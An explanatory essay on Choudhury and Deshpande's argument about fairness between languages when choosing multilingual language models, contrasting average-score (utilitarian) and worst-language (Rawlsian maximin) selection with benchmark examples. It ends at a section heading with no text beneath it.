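# Monojit Choudhury on fairness between languages in multilingual models, Rawlsian versus utilitarian

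## The problem of choosing between multilingual models

A multilingual model is a single language model trained on text in many languages, often a hundred or more. Developers build such models because most languages have too little digital text and too few human-labelled examples to support good models of their own. But multilingual models work better in some languages than in others, and two models often differ in which languages they handle well. For example, one may be better in Spanish and Catalan, and the other in Russian and Turkish. Deciding which model is better overall requires some way to weigh gains in some languages against losses in others.

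Monojit Choudhury and Amit Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, treated this as a question of distributive justice, the branch of moral philosophy about how to share out benefits. Both worked at Microsoft Research India at the time. Choudhury left Microsoft in 2023 and is now professor of natural language processing at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, according to his staff page, MBZUAI's *Monojit Choudhury*. The two applied principles from economics and ethics to results that other researchers had published, without running new experiments. They concluded that people who pick the model with the highest average score are applying a utilitarian principle without saying so. They favoured a rule drawn from the philosopher John Rawls, which picks the model that performs best on its worst-served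 language.

### The models, then and now

The leading multilingual models when Choudhury and Deshpande wrote were Google's mBERT and Facebook's XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R), both since superseded. They could not hold a conversation or follow instructions, and using one for a task required two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learned to fill in missing words in raw text from around a hundred languages. In fine-tuning, it learned a single task from labelled examples, such as news articles that people had sorted by topic. Labelled examples were plentiful in English but scarce or absent in almost every other language.

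These models became popular because labelled examples in one language could improve results in many others. A team could fine-tune XLM-R on labelled English news articles, then run it on Swahili ones and often get usable results without any labelled Swahili. Researchers call this zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, and they call the language that supplies the labelled examples, here English, the pivot language. Languages with little labelled data stood to gain most. But Choudhury and Deshpande quote a 2020 finding by Shijie Wu and Mark Dredze that training on many languages together slightly hurts the ones with the most data.

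Users of current models type requests in their own language without fine-tuning the model first, but the differences between languages remain. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, February 2026) compared three widely used models with native speakers in 12 languages. Linguists adapted 40 short English scenarios, each with a yes-or-no question, into 11 other languages, each working in their own mother tongue. In one scenario, John deceives Mary, "Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Forty native speakers of each language, 480 people in all, answered every question three times. GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 did the same in 40 separate runs per language. The table gives the paper's estimates of the share of correct answers.

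| Language | Native speakers | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Catalan | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Dutch | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| English | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| German | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Greek | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Italian | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Japanese | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
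| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Turkish | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The human scores are within four points of each other, while DeepSeek-V3's range from 0.93 in Italian to 0.51 in Japanese, about what random guessing would give. None of the three models does best in English. The low Japanese scores are odd, since Japanese has a great deal of digital text. They may have as much to do with the test as with the language, because all 40 items follow one narrow sentence pattern. The list also includes no language with really scarce data. The table is therefore good evidence that large gaps between languages persisted after mBERT, but weaker evidence about which languages are worst off.

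All three models are also old by now. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (August 2026) reported on five newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They kept the questions and answers in English and changed only the language of the passage. Every model did worse when the passage was not in English. The average score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.456 for English passages and 0.078 lower across 16 other languages, a loss of about 17%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest English score and the largest loss. The average loss was already 0.061 in Portuguese, which has plenty of data, so the gap is largely between English and other languages. Part of it may come from the scoring, because a model that has read the English passage can reuse its wording. But human judges, who compared pairs of answers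 without knowing which was which, also preferred the answer based on the passage in the better-resourced language in 62% of the cases where they had a preference.

The gaps are much larger for languages with very little text. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (October 2026) reports that the best open models score near 99% on linguistic tests in the best-resourced languages, while all the models it covers score 60 to 69% in the least-resourced, where guessing yields 50%. Translation looks more hopeful. On the *M-GATE* benchmark (2026), the average score for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive model releases, with the best recent models at about 0.74, while the average for high-resource languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. In the meantime, the choice of model can matter a good deal. On the medical questions of *HealMed* (2026),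 proprietary models average 79 to 84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, and no open or medically specialised model scores above 60%.

### When neither model wins everywhere

Choudhury and Deshpande introduce their problem with an imaginary researcher who has built two models, A and B. She tests them on XNLI, a benchmark in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. XNLI has training data in English and test data in 15 languages. Model A does better in 10 languages, B does better in 3, and they tie in 2. The problem is to decide which model is better.

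She could count the languages in which each model does better, which favors A. She could also compare averages, medians or geometric means, which may not agree with the count. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that A's ten wins are by one point each and B's three wins are by five points each. A's wins then total ten points and B's fifteen, so B has the higher average although it loses in most languages. Choudhury and Deshpande call this choice the Multilingual Model Selection Problem.

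The comprehension study provides an example of this problem. Moskvina and colleagues describe GPT-4o as the most accurate model overall because it led in four languages and shared the lead in three more. But Grok-3 has a higher average score in the table, about 0.83 compared with 0.81 for GPT-4o. In the printed scores, Grok-3 is ahead of GPT-4o in six languages and behind in five. If only statistically reliable differences are counted, GPT-4o is ahead in five languages and Grok-3 in four. These comparisons are all correct, but they measure different things, and it is unclear which of them "most accurate overall" refers to.

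The problem arises only if one model has to serve all the languages. A company that can send its Catalan users to GPT-4o and its Russian users to Grok-3 can use the higher-scoring model for each language. Choudhury and Deshpande consider cases where this is not possible, including the choice between suppliers that each offer a package covering many languages.

Let $a_{ij}$ be the accuracy of model A on task $i$ in language $j$. With $m$ tasks and $n$ languages, A's performance vector $a = (a_{11}, \ldots, a_{mn})$ has $m \times n$ entries, and model B has a vector $b$ of the same length. Choosing between A and B then means comparing these two vectors, regardless of how the developers built the models.

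Choosing between two models is easy when one Pareto-dominates the other. Model A Pareto-dominates model B if $a_{ij} \geq b_{ij}$ for every task and every language. (The usual definition also requires A to be strictly better somewhere, since otherwise two identical models would dominate each other.) If A dominates B, its average and its lowest score are both at least as high as B's, so a utilitarian and a Rawlsian can both accept replacing B with A.

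But a model that does worse than its rival in even one language does not dominate it, even if it is ten points better in fourteen languages and only a tenth of a point worse in the fifteenth. Each language or task that researchers add to a test is another on which a model can fall behind and so fail to dominate. Neither model dominates the other in the XNLI example, and the same is true of every pair of models in the table above.

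Choudhury and Deshpande distinguish between "Pareto-optimal" and "Pareto-efficient", which economists normally treat as synonyms. They call a model Pareto-optimal if no rival dominates it, which is the standard definition. When they go through published results, they call a model "Pareto-efficient" if it dominates all its rivals, which is a far stronger condition. GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 are all Pareto-optimal on the comprehension test, but none is Pareto-efficient in this sense.

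Choudhury and Deshpande's reanalysis of two benchmarks from 2020 shows how often one model dominates the others in practice. On XGLUE, they compared mBERT, XLM-R and a model called Unicoder over nine tasks. Unicoder had the highest average on seven tasks but dominated both rivals on only three. On XTREME, XLM-R had the highest average on all nine tasks and dominated on five. These counts treat each task separately, and no model dominated across all tasks and languages together on either benchmark. Earlier critics of averaging had noticed that clear winners are rare and proposed delaying the choice until better tests existed. Choudhury and Deshpande reply that a model that wins everywhere is unlikely to appear soon, and that people have to choose in the meantime.

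### Languages or their speakers

A performance vector has one entry per task for each language, whether the language has a billion speakers or a few hundred thousand. Choudhury and Deshpande want to apply principles of distributive justice to these vectors. They acknowledge that such principles assume the recipient is an individual or a group of individuals, whereas they treat the language itself as the recipient. They call this view "language as an entity" and contrast it with "language as a group of individuals".

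Their reason is the limits of existing benchmarks. If a language stands for its users, the technology should be judged by how useful it is to them, which test scores do not measure. Speakers of some languages might benefit far more from a predictive keyboard or speech recognition than from a system that judges whether one sentence follows from another. No multilingual benchmark of the time recorded such benefits, so they consider the user-based approach important but say it "cannot be operationalized". If a language is instead an entity with its own vocabulary, syntax and resources, a fixed set of linguistic tasks is a sensible way to assess how well a model handles it.

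The obvious objection is that justice is owed to people, not to languages. Bad parsing of Swahili may hurt someone who depends on software that does it, but if nobody used such software, it is hard to see who would have a complaint.

The two views also lead to different judgments in practice. DeepSeek-V3 scores 0.77 in Catalan and 0.91 in Spanish, so Catalan is among the languages the model serves badly. But if we count people rather than languages, it matters that most Catalan speakers also know Spanish and can switch to it, while few Japanese speakers can switch to another language. Counting languages also requires deciding what counts as a separate language. Da Silva and Eicher had to leave Ayacucho Quechua out of their main ranking by resources because the published list did not make clear where that variety belongs. If languages are the recipients, splitting Quechua into several languages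 creates new claimants, even though each speaker is owed the same as before.

Choudhury and Deshpande's argument does not meet this objection, because it concerns what researchers can measure. It shows that anyone working with benchmark scores must take the language as the unit of comparison, but not that languages have claims of their own. The value of linguistic diversity does not establish such claims either. Choudhury later told MBZUAI that without a conscious effort the world risks "losing the great diversity of knowledge that we have developed", which is a good reason to want languages to survive. But a thing can be worth preserving, as an old building is, without being owed a fair share, and the loss Choudhury describes is a loss to people.

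It is more defensible to read a score for Swahili as a rough proxy for what Swahili speakers get from the model. The mathematics works just as well on that reading, but the number of speakers becomes relevant, and a performance vector alone does not include it.

Choudhury and Deshpande's most general recommendation is that all empirical studies of multilingual models state which principles of fairness and efficiency they follow when they draw conclusions or recommend a model. As far as they had seen, researchers gave no formal justification for the statistic they used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average accuracy of 94.0% on a knowledge test in 42 languages, from French to Chichewa, against 93.6% for the earlier Claude Fable 5. It still gives no reason for choosing the average. A model with 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the last would also average 94.0%,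 and a Chichewa speaker cannot tell from the two averages whether the newer model is better or worse in Chichewa. If developers published all 42 scores and named the principle behind their summary, readers who held a different principle could redo the comparison.

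## The utilitarian view: choose the highest average

Utilitarianism is the view that the best choice produces the most benefit overall, whoever receives it. For multilingual models, that suggests choosing the one with the highest average score across languages. If a benchmark has the same number of questions in every language, the model with the highest average accuracy also answers the most questions correctly. A gain or loss in any language changes the average, whereas a rule based only on the lowest score doesn't count scores in the other languages.

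### Proposition 1 and the choice of weights

Choudhury and Deshpande connect averaging to Pareto-optimality through a standard theorem, their Proposition 1. The theorem assumes that the set of available performance vectors is convex, meaning any mix of two vectors in the set is also in the set. For models A and B with vectors $a$ and $b$, the mixes are $pa + (1-p)b$, where $p$ is between 0 and 1. A team can produce such a mix by using A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. For example, tossing a fair coin for each request gives every language an expected score halfway between A's and B's.

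If the set is convex, a model is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises the weighted sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\,a_{ij}$$

for some non-negative weights $w_{ij}$ that add up to 1. (Weights of zero allow a minor exception. If a language counts for nothing, a model can share the highest weighted sum with a rival that equals it everywhere else and beats it in that language.)

The case of two languages shows why. Each model is a point on a graph, with its score in one language on the horizontal axis and its score in the other on the vertical axis. The Pareto-optimal models lie along the upper right edge of the set. Because the set is convex, this edge has no dents, so a straight line can touch it at any point with no model beyond the line. The line's slope gives the weights for which the model at that point has the highest weighted average.

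In practice people usually choose between a few finished models, and then there may be Pareto-optimal models that no weighted average selects. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that model X scores 0.80 in one language and 0.40 in another, Y scores 0.40 and 0.80, and Z scores 0.55 in both. All three are Pareto-optimal because none dominates another. But whatever the weights, X or Y has a weighted average of at least 0.60, while Z always has 0.55, so no weighted average selects Z, the most balanced of the three. Tossing a coin between X and Y for each request would give both languages an expected score of 0.60, which beats Z. But a school that tosses the coin once and installs the chosen model leaves the speakers of one language with 0.40.

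Choudhury and Deshpande stress that the theorem does not determine which weights to use. Someone who cares mostly about Hindi and someone who cares mostly about Bodo, a much smaller language of north-eastern India, can both pick Pareto-optimal models. In a convex set, even the model with the highest minimum score has the highest weighted average under some set of weights. Proposition 1 is therefore not an argument for equal weights or for choosing utilitarianism over its rivals. Choudhury and Deshpande call equal weights the natural choice, but they accept a weighted average only if the scores are first calibrated against each other, taking into account how much data each language has and how difficult and useful each task is.

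Developers face the same question in training. When they train one translation model on several language pairs, they usually give each pair a fixed weight. According to *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023), they set these weights beforehand to express their own preferences about the balance between pairs.

### Harsanyi against Rawls

The economist John Harsanyi gave a moral argument for averaging in the 1950s and later defended it against Rawls. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, starts from a wealthy capitalist who prefers capitalism because he is rich under it. That is a personal preference. To make a moral judgment, he would have to choose between social systems as if he did not know his own place in them. Suppose a society has $n$ members and he has the same chance, $1/n$, of being any of them. If $u_i$ is the utility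 of person $i$, meaning how well that person's life goes by his or her own preferences, then his expected utility is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i,$$

which is the average utility of the society. If he maximises expected utility, as Harsanyi thinks a rational person must, he picks the system with the highest average.

Rawls used a similar thought experiment, the "original position", in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own position or talents. But he did not let them assign probabilities to the positions. He argued that they would follow maximin, judging each option by its worst outcome. This leads to his difference principle, under which inequalities must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

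Harsanyi thought maximin was an irrational way to make decisions. He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that required a flight. Because the plane might crash, maximin rules out the Chicago job, however small the risk. He also objected that, as a moral principle, maximin puts the slightest interest of the worst-off person ahead of the most important interests of everyone else. Suppose a doctor has only enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Under the difference principle, the doctor must treat the cancer patient, who would gain a few months, even though the drug would restore the other patient to normal health.

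The same thing can happen with models. Suppose one model scores 0.90 in fourteen languages and 0.50 in a fifteenth, while another scores 0.60 in the fourteen and 0.51 in the fifteenth. Maximin picks the second model because its lowest score is one point higher, even though it scores thirty points lower in each of the other fourteen languages.

Harsanyi wrote his critique in 1973, and Rawls answered it before it appeared in print. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called maximin as a criterion of equity and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things", and said his reasons for the first did not depend on the second. This answers the Chicago example well. The traveller will almost certainly never experience the crash, but in an unequal society somebody is worst off, and a model with unequal scores serves some language worst. The distinction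 does not help with the antibiotic example, which involves no uncertainty. Rawls replied to that example that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", not meant for small-scale decisions such as a doctor's.

Harsanyi called this a "singularly inept defense". He pointed out that a whole country also has to decide whether to give scarce medical care to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and he asked what number of people could mark the boundary between small cases and large ones. He is right that no number could, but Rawls can draw the line by the kind of decision instead. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, the people in Rawls's thought experiment choose the basic structure of their society once and irrevocably, and all their future prospects depend on it. Choosing a language model is rarely like that, since a buyer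 can usually replace it a year later. A follower of Rawls could keep maximin for basic institutions and still choose language models by their average, so Choudhury and Deshpande need a separate reason to apply maximin to models.

Rawls's conditions for using maximin as a rule for choice can help somewhat here. First, the chooser has little or no basis for estimating how likely each outcome is. Second, the maximin option guarantees an outcome she can live with, so she cares relatively little about gaining more. Third, every alternative carries a risk of an outcome she could not accept. Rawls later said that the second and third conditions mattered most, and the first much less. If one model is usable in all fifteen languages and its rival is slightly better in fourteen but useless in the fifteenth, playing safe is sensible. If the two models' lowest scores are 0.50 and 0.51, playing safe is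 not sensible, because it secures almost nothing extra. A utilitarian can accept both conclusions, provided she averages how useful the models are to people rather than their raw accuracy.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals, not technical points of decision theory. In his view, Rawls's version of the thought experiment expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's expresses impersonality. If so, no further calculation will settle the dispute. Harsanyi accepted that maximin can be a useful approximation in applied work, such as setting income tax rates, because it requires less detailed comparison of how much different people benefit. We can learn very little from test scores about how much people benefit, so this concession matters more for language models than his examples do.

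### Counting languages and counting people

In Harsanyi's thought experiment, every person has the same chance of being picked. An unweighted average across languages instead gives every language the same chance. Choudhury and Deshpande call this average utilitarian, which fits their treatment of a language as an entity. A classical utilitarian counts people, so would give Hindi far more weight than Bodo.

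Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, offer a measure that covers both approaches and everything in between. They divide the performance in each language $l$ by the best possible performance on the task, which gives a utility $u_l$ between 0 and 1. Where nobody knows the best possible performance, they use the best that any language has reached. The weight of a language depends on its number of speakers $n_l$ and an exponent $\tau$:

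$$M_\tau = \sum_{l} d_l^{(\tau)} u_l, \qquad d_l^{(\tau)} = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{l'} n_{l'}^{\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 1$, each language counts in proportion to its number of speakers. With $\tau = 0$, all languages count equally. With $\tau = 0.5$, a language with a hundred times as many speakers as another has ten times its weight.

An example with two invented models and two real languages shows how much depends on $\tau$. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, 2022) lists 691.6 million speakers for Hindi and 1.6 million for Bodo.

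| Model | Hindi score | Bodo score | Average with τ = 0 | Average with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.600 | 0.799 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.750 |

B has the higher average if the two languages count equally. If every speaker counts equally ($\tau = 1$), Hindi has 99.8% of the weight, so the Bodo scores hardly affect the result and A has the higher average. B scores 0.20 higher than A in Bodo and 0.05 lower in Hindi, so B has the higher average as long as Hindi has less than four times the weight of Bodo, which is the case when $\tau$ is below about 0.23.

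A utilitarian who counts people could still prefer B if a point matters more to Bodo speakers. But there are 432 Hindi speakers for every Bodo speaker, so each Bodo speaker's gain would have to matter more than 432 times as much as each Hindi speaker's loss. This is possible if A is useless in Bodo and Hindi speakers barely notice the difference between A and B. Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that true utility may depend on performance in a complex, non-linear way, but their measure does not model this.

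Khanuja and colleagues count anyone who speaks a language as a first, second or third language, so many people appear two or three times in their speaker numbers. The numbers for 23 languages add up to about 1.57 billion, more than the population of India. Someone who speaks both Bodo and Hindi adds weight to both, though she may need good performance in only one.

The choice of $\tau$ also affects which languages developers should work on next. When Blasi and colleagues emphasized the number of speakers, the priorities were Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish and other large languages that already had fairly good technology. Intermediate values favoured languages that are both large and badly served, such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. Values close to $\tau = 0$ favoured languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri. At the time, the number of papers about a language did not closely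 follow its number of users, and the users' economic output was a better predictor.

### User numbers in content moderation

According to Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*, most online platforms take a utilitarian approach to detecting harmful posts, investing where they have the most users, in English and Spanish first. Mukherjee and Mathew call this regressive because it leaves smaller and more vulnerable communities with tools that misread their slang and miss the risks they face. They give no figures on platform spending, so their description of current practice rests mainly on their long experience in trust and safety or platform policy.

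They propose a "capabilities approach", which judges a platform by what its users can do there, such as taking part in a discussion safely. To choose where to invest, they suggest a risk score $R = f(\text{vulnerability}, \text{service impact})$. Vulnerability covers conflict, social instability and large numbers of young users. Service impact covers how much a community relies on the platform and how bad its current tools are. They do not specify the function $f$.

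A utilitarian could agree with much of this. User numbers are a poor measure of benefit if a missed threat in a conflict zone can lead to deaths while a missed insult elsewhere causes annoyance. Mukherjee and Mathew defend their targeting much as a utilitarian would, by saying that it finds the greatest gains in capability. The main disagreement is over population, which their risk score does not include. A community of one million and a community of sixty million get the same score if their vulnerability and service impact are the same, whereas a utilitarian would help the larger one first if the cost were the same. Elsewhere, Mukherjee and Mathew do consider population, saying that languages with few digital resources and "medium-high speaker populations" should automatically qualify for support.

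### Objections to averaging

Choudhury and Deshpande had not come across any study that used a weighted average to compare models. They presumed that weights are hard to determine and justify, and pointed out that two teams using different weights could each present its model as the best. But equal weights also need a justification, because in the Hindi and Bodo example they make one Bodo speaker count as much as 432 Hindi speakers. Some people may want that, but anyone who assumes it should say so.

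They also objected that the right weights may change after deployment, as different people start using the model or some tasks become more useful. This matters more when the current weights are close to the point where the winner changes. Model A stays ahead of B as long as Hindi has more than four times the weight of Bodo, and no realistic change in the number of speakers would bring the ratio down from 432 to four. If the winner changed at a ratio of 400, a small error in the census could change which model wins. Researchers could report the range of weights for which their preferred model wins, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the weights.

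Their more fundamental objection is that averaging conflicts with the aim of helping languages with little labelled data. Khanuja and colleagues similarly warn that a higher average may only make the "rich richer". This is a strong objection to weighting by speakers, and it has some force against equal weights, since a ten-point gain in Hindi then cancels a ten-point loss in Bodo. It is a weak objection to weighted averages in general, because anyone who wants to favour Bodo can give it more weight. In the example, B has the higher average whenever Bodo gets more than 20% of the weight.

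Developers already do something similar in training. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method, which raises each language's share of the available text to a power below 1 and rescales the results. This method resembles the measure of Blasi and colleagues but uses the amount of text instead of the number of speakers. XLM-R used a power of about 0.3 and mBERT about 0.7. In one large collection of web text, English has over 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba. A power of 0.3 reduces that ratio to about 31.

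But extra weight in training does not always help. With a power of 0.3 and a typical training budget, a model reads the text of the smallest languages over a hundred times. Chung and colleagues found that larger models then overfit, learning those texts too closely and doing worse on new ones. Their method, which spreads training as evenly as possible but limits how often any text repeats, gave better results than the standard method. *On the Pareto Front of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) reports a related effect in translation. When the researchers cut the English-Chinese training data from 10 million examples to 260,000, a larger share of training could go together with worse performance. These results limit how far developers can help a language by repeating its text, but they don't justify giving the language less weight when choosing between finished models.

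Larger weights resolve only part of the objection. A fixed weight doesn't depend on a language's score, so Bodo would keep its extra weight even if it became the best-served language. Unless Bodo has all the weight, large enough gains in other languages can still outweigh any loss in Bodo. Weights therefore cannot express the view that certain losses are unacceptable whatever others gain.

Choudhury and Deshpande still give a procedure for researchers who have a strong reason to be utilitarian. These researchers choose the model that Pareto-dominates all the others, if there is one. Otherwise, they choose the model with the highest average, weighted or unweighted. If several models have top averages that are equal or "sufficiently close", they choose the one with the highest minimum.

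They do not say how close two averages must be to count as tied, and comparing models pair by pair can produce a cycle. Suppose averages within 0.01 of each other count as tied, and three models have averages of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and lowest scores of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. The 0.81 model ties with the 0.82 model on average and beats it on lowest score, and the 0.80 model beats the 0.81 model in the same way. But the 0.82 model beats the 0.80 model because its average is 0.02 higher. Researchers can avoid the cycle by first keeping every model within 0.01 of the highest average and then comparing their lowest scores, which selects the 0.81 model.

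## The Rawlsian view: choose the best result for the worst-served language

The Rawlsian rule, or maximin, puts the lowest score first instead of using it only to break ties. It selects the model that achieves

$$\max_{a}\,\min_{i,j}\,a_{ij}.$$

Choudhury and Deshpande favour this rule, called maximin, over averaging because it better suits the aim of helping languages with little labelled data. They also argue for it formally, deriving it from principles of fairness and trying to show that a cautious utilitarian would make the same choice.

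### Deriving maximin

The derivation combines Pareto efficiency with what Choudhury and Deshpande call the "least difference principle". Suppose model A scores 0.40 in one language and 0.80 in another, model B scores 0.50 and 0.70, and they tie everywhere else. The principle favours B because it narrows the gap. In general, B is better whenever

$$a_{ij} < b_{ij} < b_{kl} < a_{kl}$$

and all the other scores are equal.

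They add two conditions for a "well-behaved" ranking. Under the symmetry condition, rearranging the scores of both models in the same way must not change which model ranks higher, so no language gets special treatment. Under the rescaling condition, applying the same increasing function to every score must not change the ranking. They reason that a change in training or testing that affects all accuracies similarly should not reorder the models. They state in Proposition 2 that, if the set of available vectors is convex, any choice that meets all these requirements must maximise the lowest score. They take this from a theorem that Hammond and Strasnick each published in 1976 and Yaari restated in 1981 in *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash*.

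The rescaling condition already excludes ranking models by their average score. A model with scores of 0.80 and 0.36 has an average of 0.58, which beats a model with 0.57 in both languages. Taking the square root of every score gives the first model about 0.89 and 0.60, an average of 0.747, and the second model about 0.755 in both. The second model now wins, although the order of the scores has not changed. A ranking that meets the condition can use only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them. Ranking models by their median or best score would also satisfy both conditions, but the least difference principle excludes those rankings.

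That principle sets no limit on what the better-served language may lose, so it favours scores of 0.41 and 0.42 over scores of 0.40 and 0.80. Applied fourteen times in a row, it leads to the choice that Harsanyi's objection targets, in which fourteen languages lose thirty points each so that a fifteenth can gain one. Anyone who finds that result unacceptable has a reason to reject the principle.

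A weaker principle would favour B only if the worse-served language gains at least as much as the better-served one loses. Many utilitarians could accept this, since the average never falls. The principle does not lead to maximin by itself, but it does with the rescaling condition, because some increasing function stretches the gap between 0.40 and 0.41 and shrinks the gap between 0.42 and 0.80 until the gain is larger than the loss. The case for maximin depends on whether the sizes of the gaps mean anything. We can reasonably doubt that a rise from 0.40 to 0.50 is worth exactly as much as one from 0.80 to 0.90, but it is much harder to believe that a loss of 38 points might be smaller than a gain of one.

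### What Rawls himself proposed

Rawls's difference principle is about people and the institutions they live under. As *Two Interpretations of the Difference Principle* quotes it, the test for social and economic inequalities is the life situation of the least advantaged group. The quoted sentence also requires that positions with unequal rewards be open to all under fair equality of opportunity. Scores on a tagging test are a poor measure of anyone's life situation, and speakers of the lowest-scoring language are not necessarily the least advantaged.

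Choudhury and Deshpande also describe the Rawlsian aim as narrowing the gap between unequal accuracies. This is not quite right, because Rawls's principle allows a gap to widen if the worst-off gain from it. Suppose one model scores 0.60 and 0.95 in two languages, and another scores 0.59 and 0.60. The difference principle and maximin both favor the first model, although its gap is 35 points and the second model's is one. The least difference principle avoids a conflict with Rawls only because it compares cases in which the lower score rises.

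### Choosing under the worst weights

The second formal argument is for utilitarians who do not know which weights to use. For any given model, the least favourable weights put everything on its lowest score, so its worst possible weighted average is simply its lowest score. Maximin therefore selects the model whose worst possible weighted average is highest. A cautious utilitarian might work in the opposite order, first finding the weights under which even the best available model has the lowest weighted average, and then choosing the best model for those weights. By Sion's minimax theorem of 1958, both procedures reach the same value if the set of vectors is convex:

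$$\max_{a}\min_{w}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}a_{ij} \;=\; \min_{w}\max_{a}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}a_{ij}.$$

Two finished models do not form a convex set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A scores 90 in one language and 50 in another, while model B scores 50 and 90. Maximin gives 50, the lowest score of either model. If the first language has weight $w$ and the second $1 - w$, A averages $50 + 40w$ and B averages $90 - 40w$. The higher of the two averages is lowest when $w = 0.5$, where both are 70. Maximin also gives 70 only if the team may choose between the models by lottery, since a fair coin toss for each request gives both languages an expected score of 70. A team that can switch models according to the language of each request would do better by using A for the first language and B for the second, which gives 90 in both.

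Even with a lottery, a cautious utilitarian and a Rawlsian can reach the same value but choose differently. At equal weights, A, B and the coin toss all average 70, so the cautious utilitarian could pick A. A Rawlsian would reject A and choose the coin toss.

The argument for maximin also depends on how much caution is warranted. The right weights may well change over time, as Choudhury and Deshpande stress, but the argument guards against weights that ignore every language except one. Suppose one model scores 90 and 40 on two languages, and another scores 60 and 41. The second model has the higher weighted average only if the second language has more than about 97% of the weight. If each language must have at least a quarter of the weight, the lowest possible averages are 52.5 for the first model and 45.75 for the second, so a cautious utilitarian would choose the first model and a Rawlsian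 would choose the second. Choudhury and Deshpande allow the weights to be restricted using domain knowledge, but the argument then no longer leads to maximin.

### XGLUE and the choice of pivot language

Choudhury and Deshpande then apply maximin to published results. Unicoder has the highest minimum score on seven of nine XGLUE tasks, and also the highest average on seven. The two rules lead to different choices on part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, and on web page ranking. In tagging, XLM-R has the higher average (79.8 against 79.6) and Unicoder the higher minimum (56.3 against 55.2). In web page ranking, Unicoder has the highest average, but mBERT's minimum is 0.1 higher. These margins are so small that the choice of rule matters little on XGLUE.

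The full scores in *XGLUE* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark, also show which languages are worst served. On five of the nine tasks, the lowest score is in German or French, because those tasks cover only a few European languages. A Rawlsian choice on these tasks may help German or French speakers, but it does nothing for Swahili speakers. The choice also depends on which models are compared. Choudhury and Deshpande left out XLM, an older Facebook model that covers only the 15 languages of XNLI. Its XNLI minimum is 67.3, a point above Unicoder's, so including it would change the Rawlsian choice on that task. They also overlooked the Arabic scores when calculating the minimums for MLQA, a question-answering task, but correcting this does not change the order of the models.

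XGLUE compares pivot languages by fine-tuning Unicoder on XNLI data in each of the 15 languages in turn and testing it on all of them. Spanish, Greek and Turkish tied as the pivots with the highest average score.

| Pivot language | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 75.3 | 66.3 (Urdu) |
| Spanish | 76.4 | 67.7 (Swahili) |
| Greek | 76.4 | 69.1 (Swahili and Urdu) |
| Turkish | 76.4 | 69.3 (Swahili) |
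| Arabic | 76.2 | 69.3 (Urdu) |
| Swahili | 75.6 | 69.5 (Urdu) |

Choudhury and Deshpande point out that maximin breaks the three-way tie in favour of Turkish. Among all 15 pivots, it selects Swahili, which they found surprising because Swahili usually has the lowest score. English, the usual pivot, is a poor choice here under both rules.

But the case for Swahili over Turkish is weak. Switching from Turkish to Swahili raises the Swahili score by 2.1 points and the Arabic score by 0.1, but lowers the other 13, including Urdu, which falls from 70.3 to 69.5 and becomes the worst-served language. The lowest score rises by only 0.2 points, or about ten answers on a test of roughly 5,000 questions, which could easily be chance.

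Turkish and Arabic have the same lowest score, so maximin alone does not separate them. Choudhury and Deshpande recommend breaking such ties with leximin, which compares the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. Turkish ranks higher because its second-lowest score is 70.3, against 69.5 for Arabic. Leximin also ranks scores of 40 and 90 above scores of 40 and 50, which plain maximin treats as equal. Leximin does not help with near-ties, because a lead of 0.1 in the lowest score still overrides all the other scores.

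### XTREME and scores near zero

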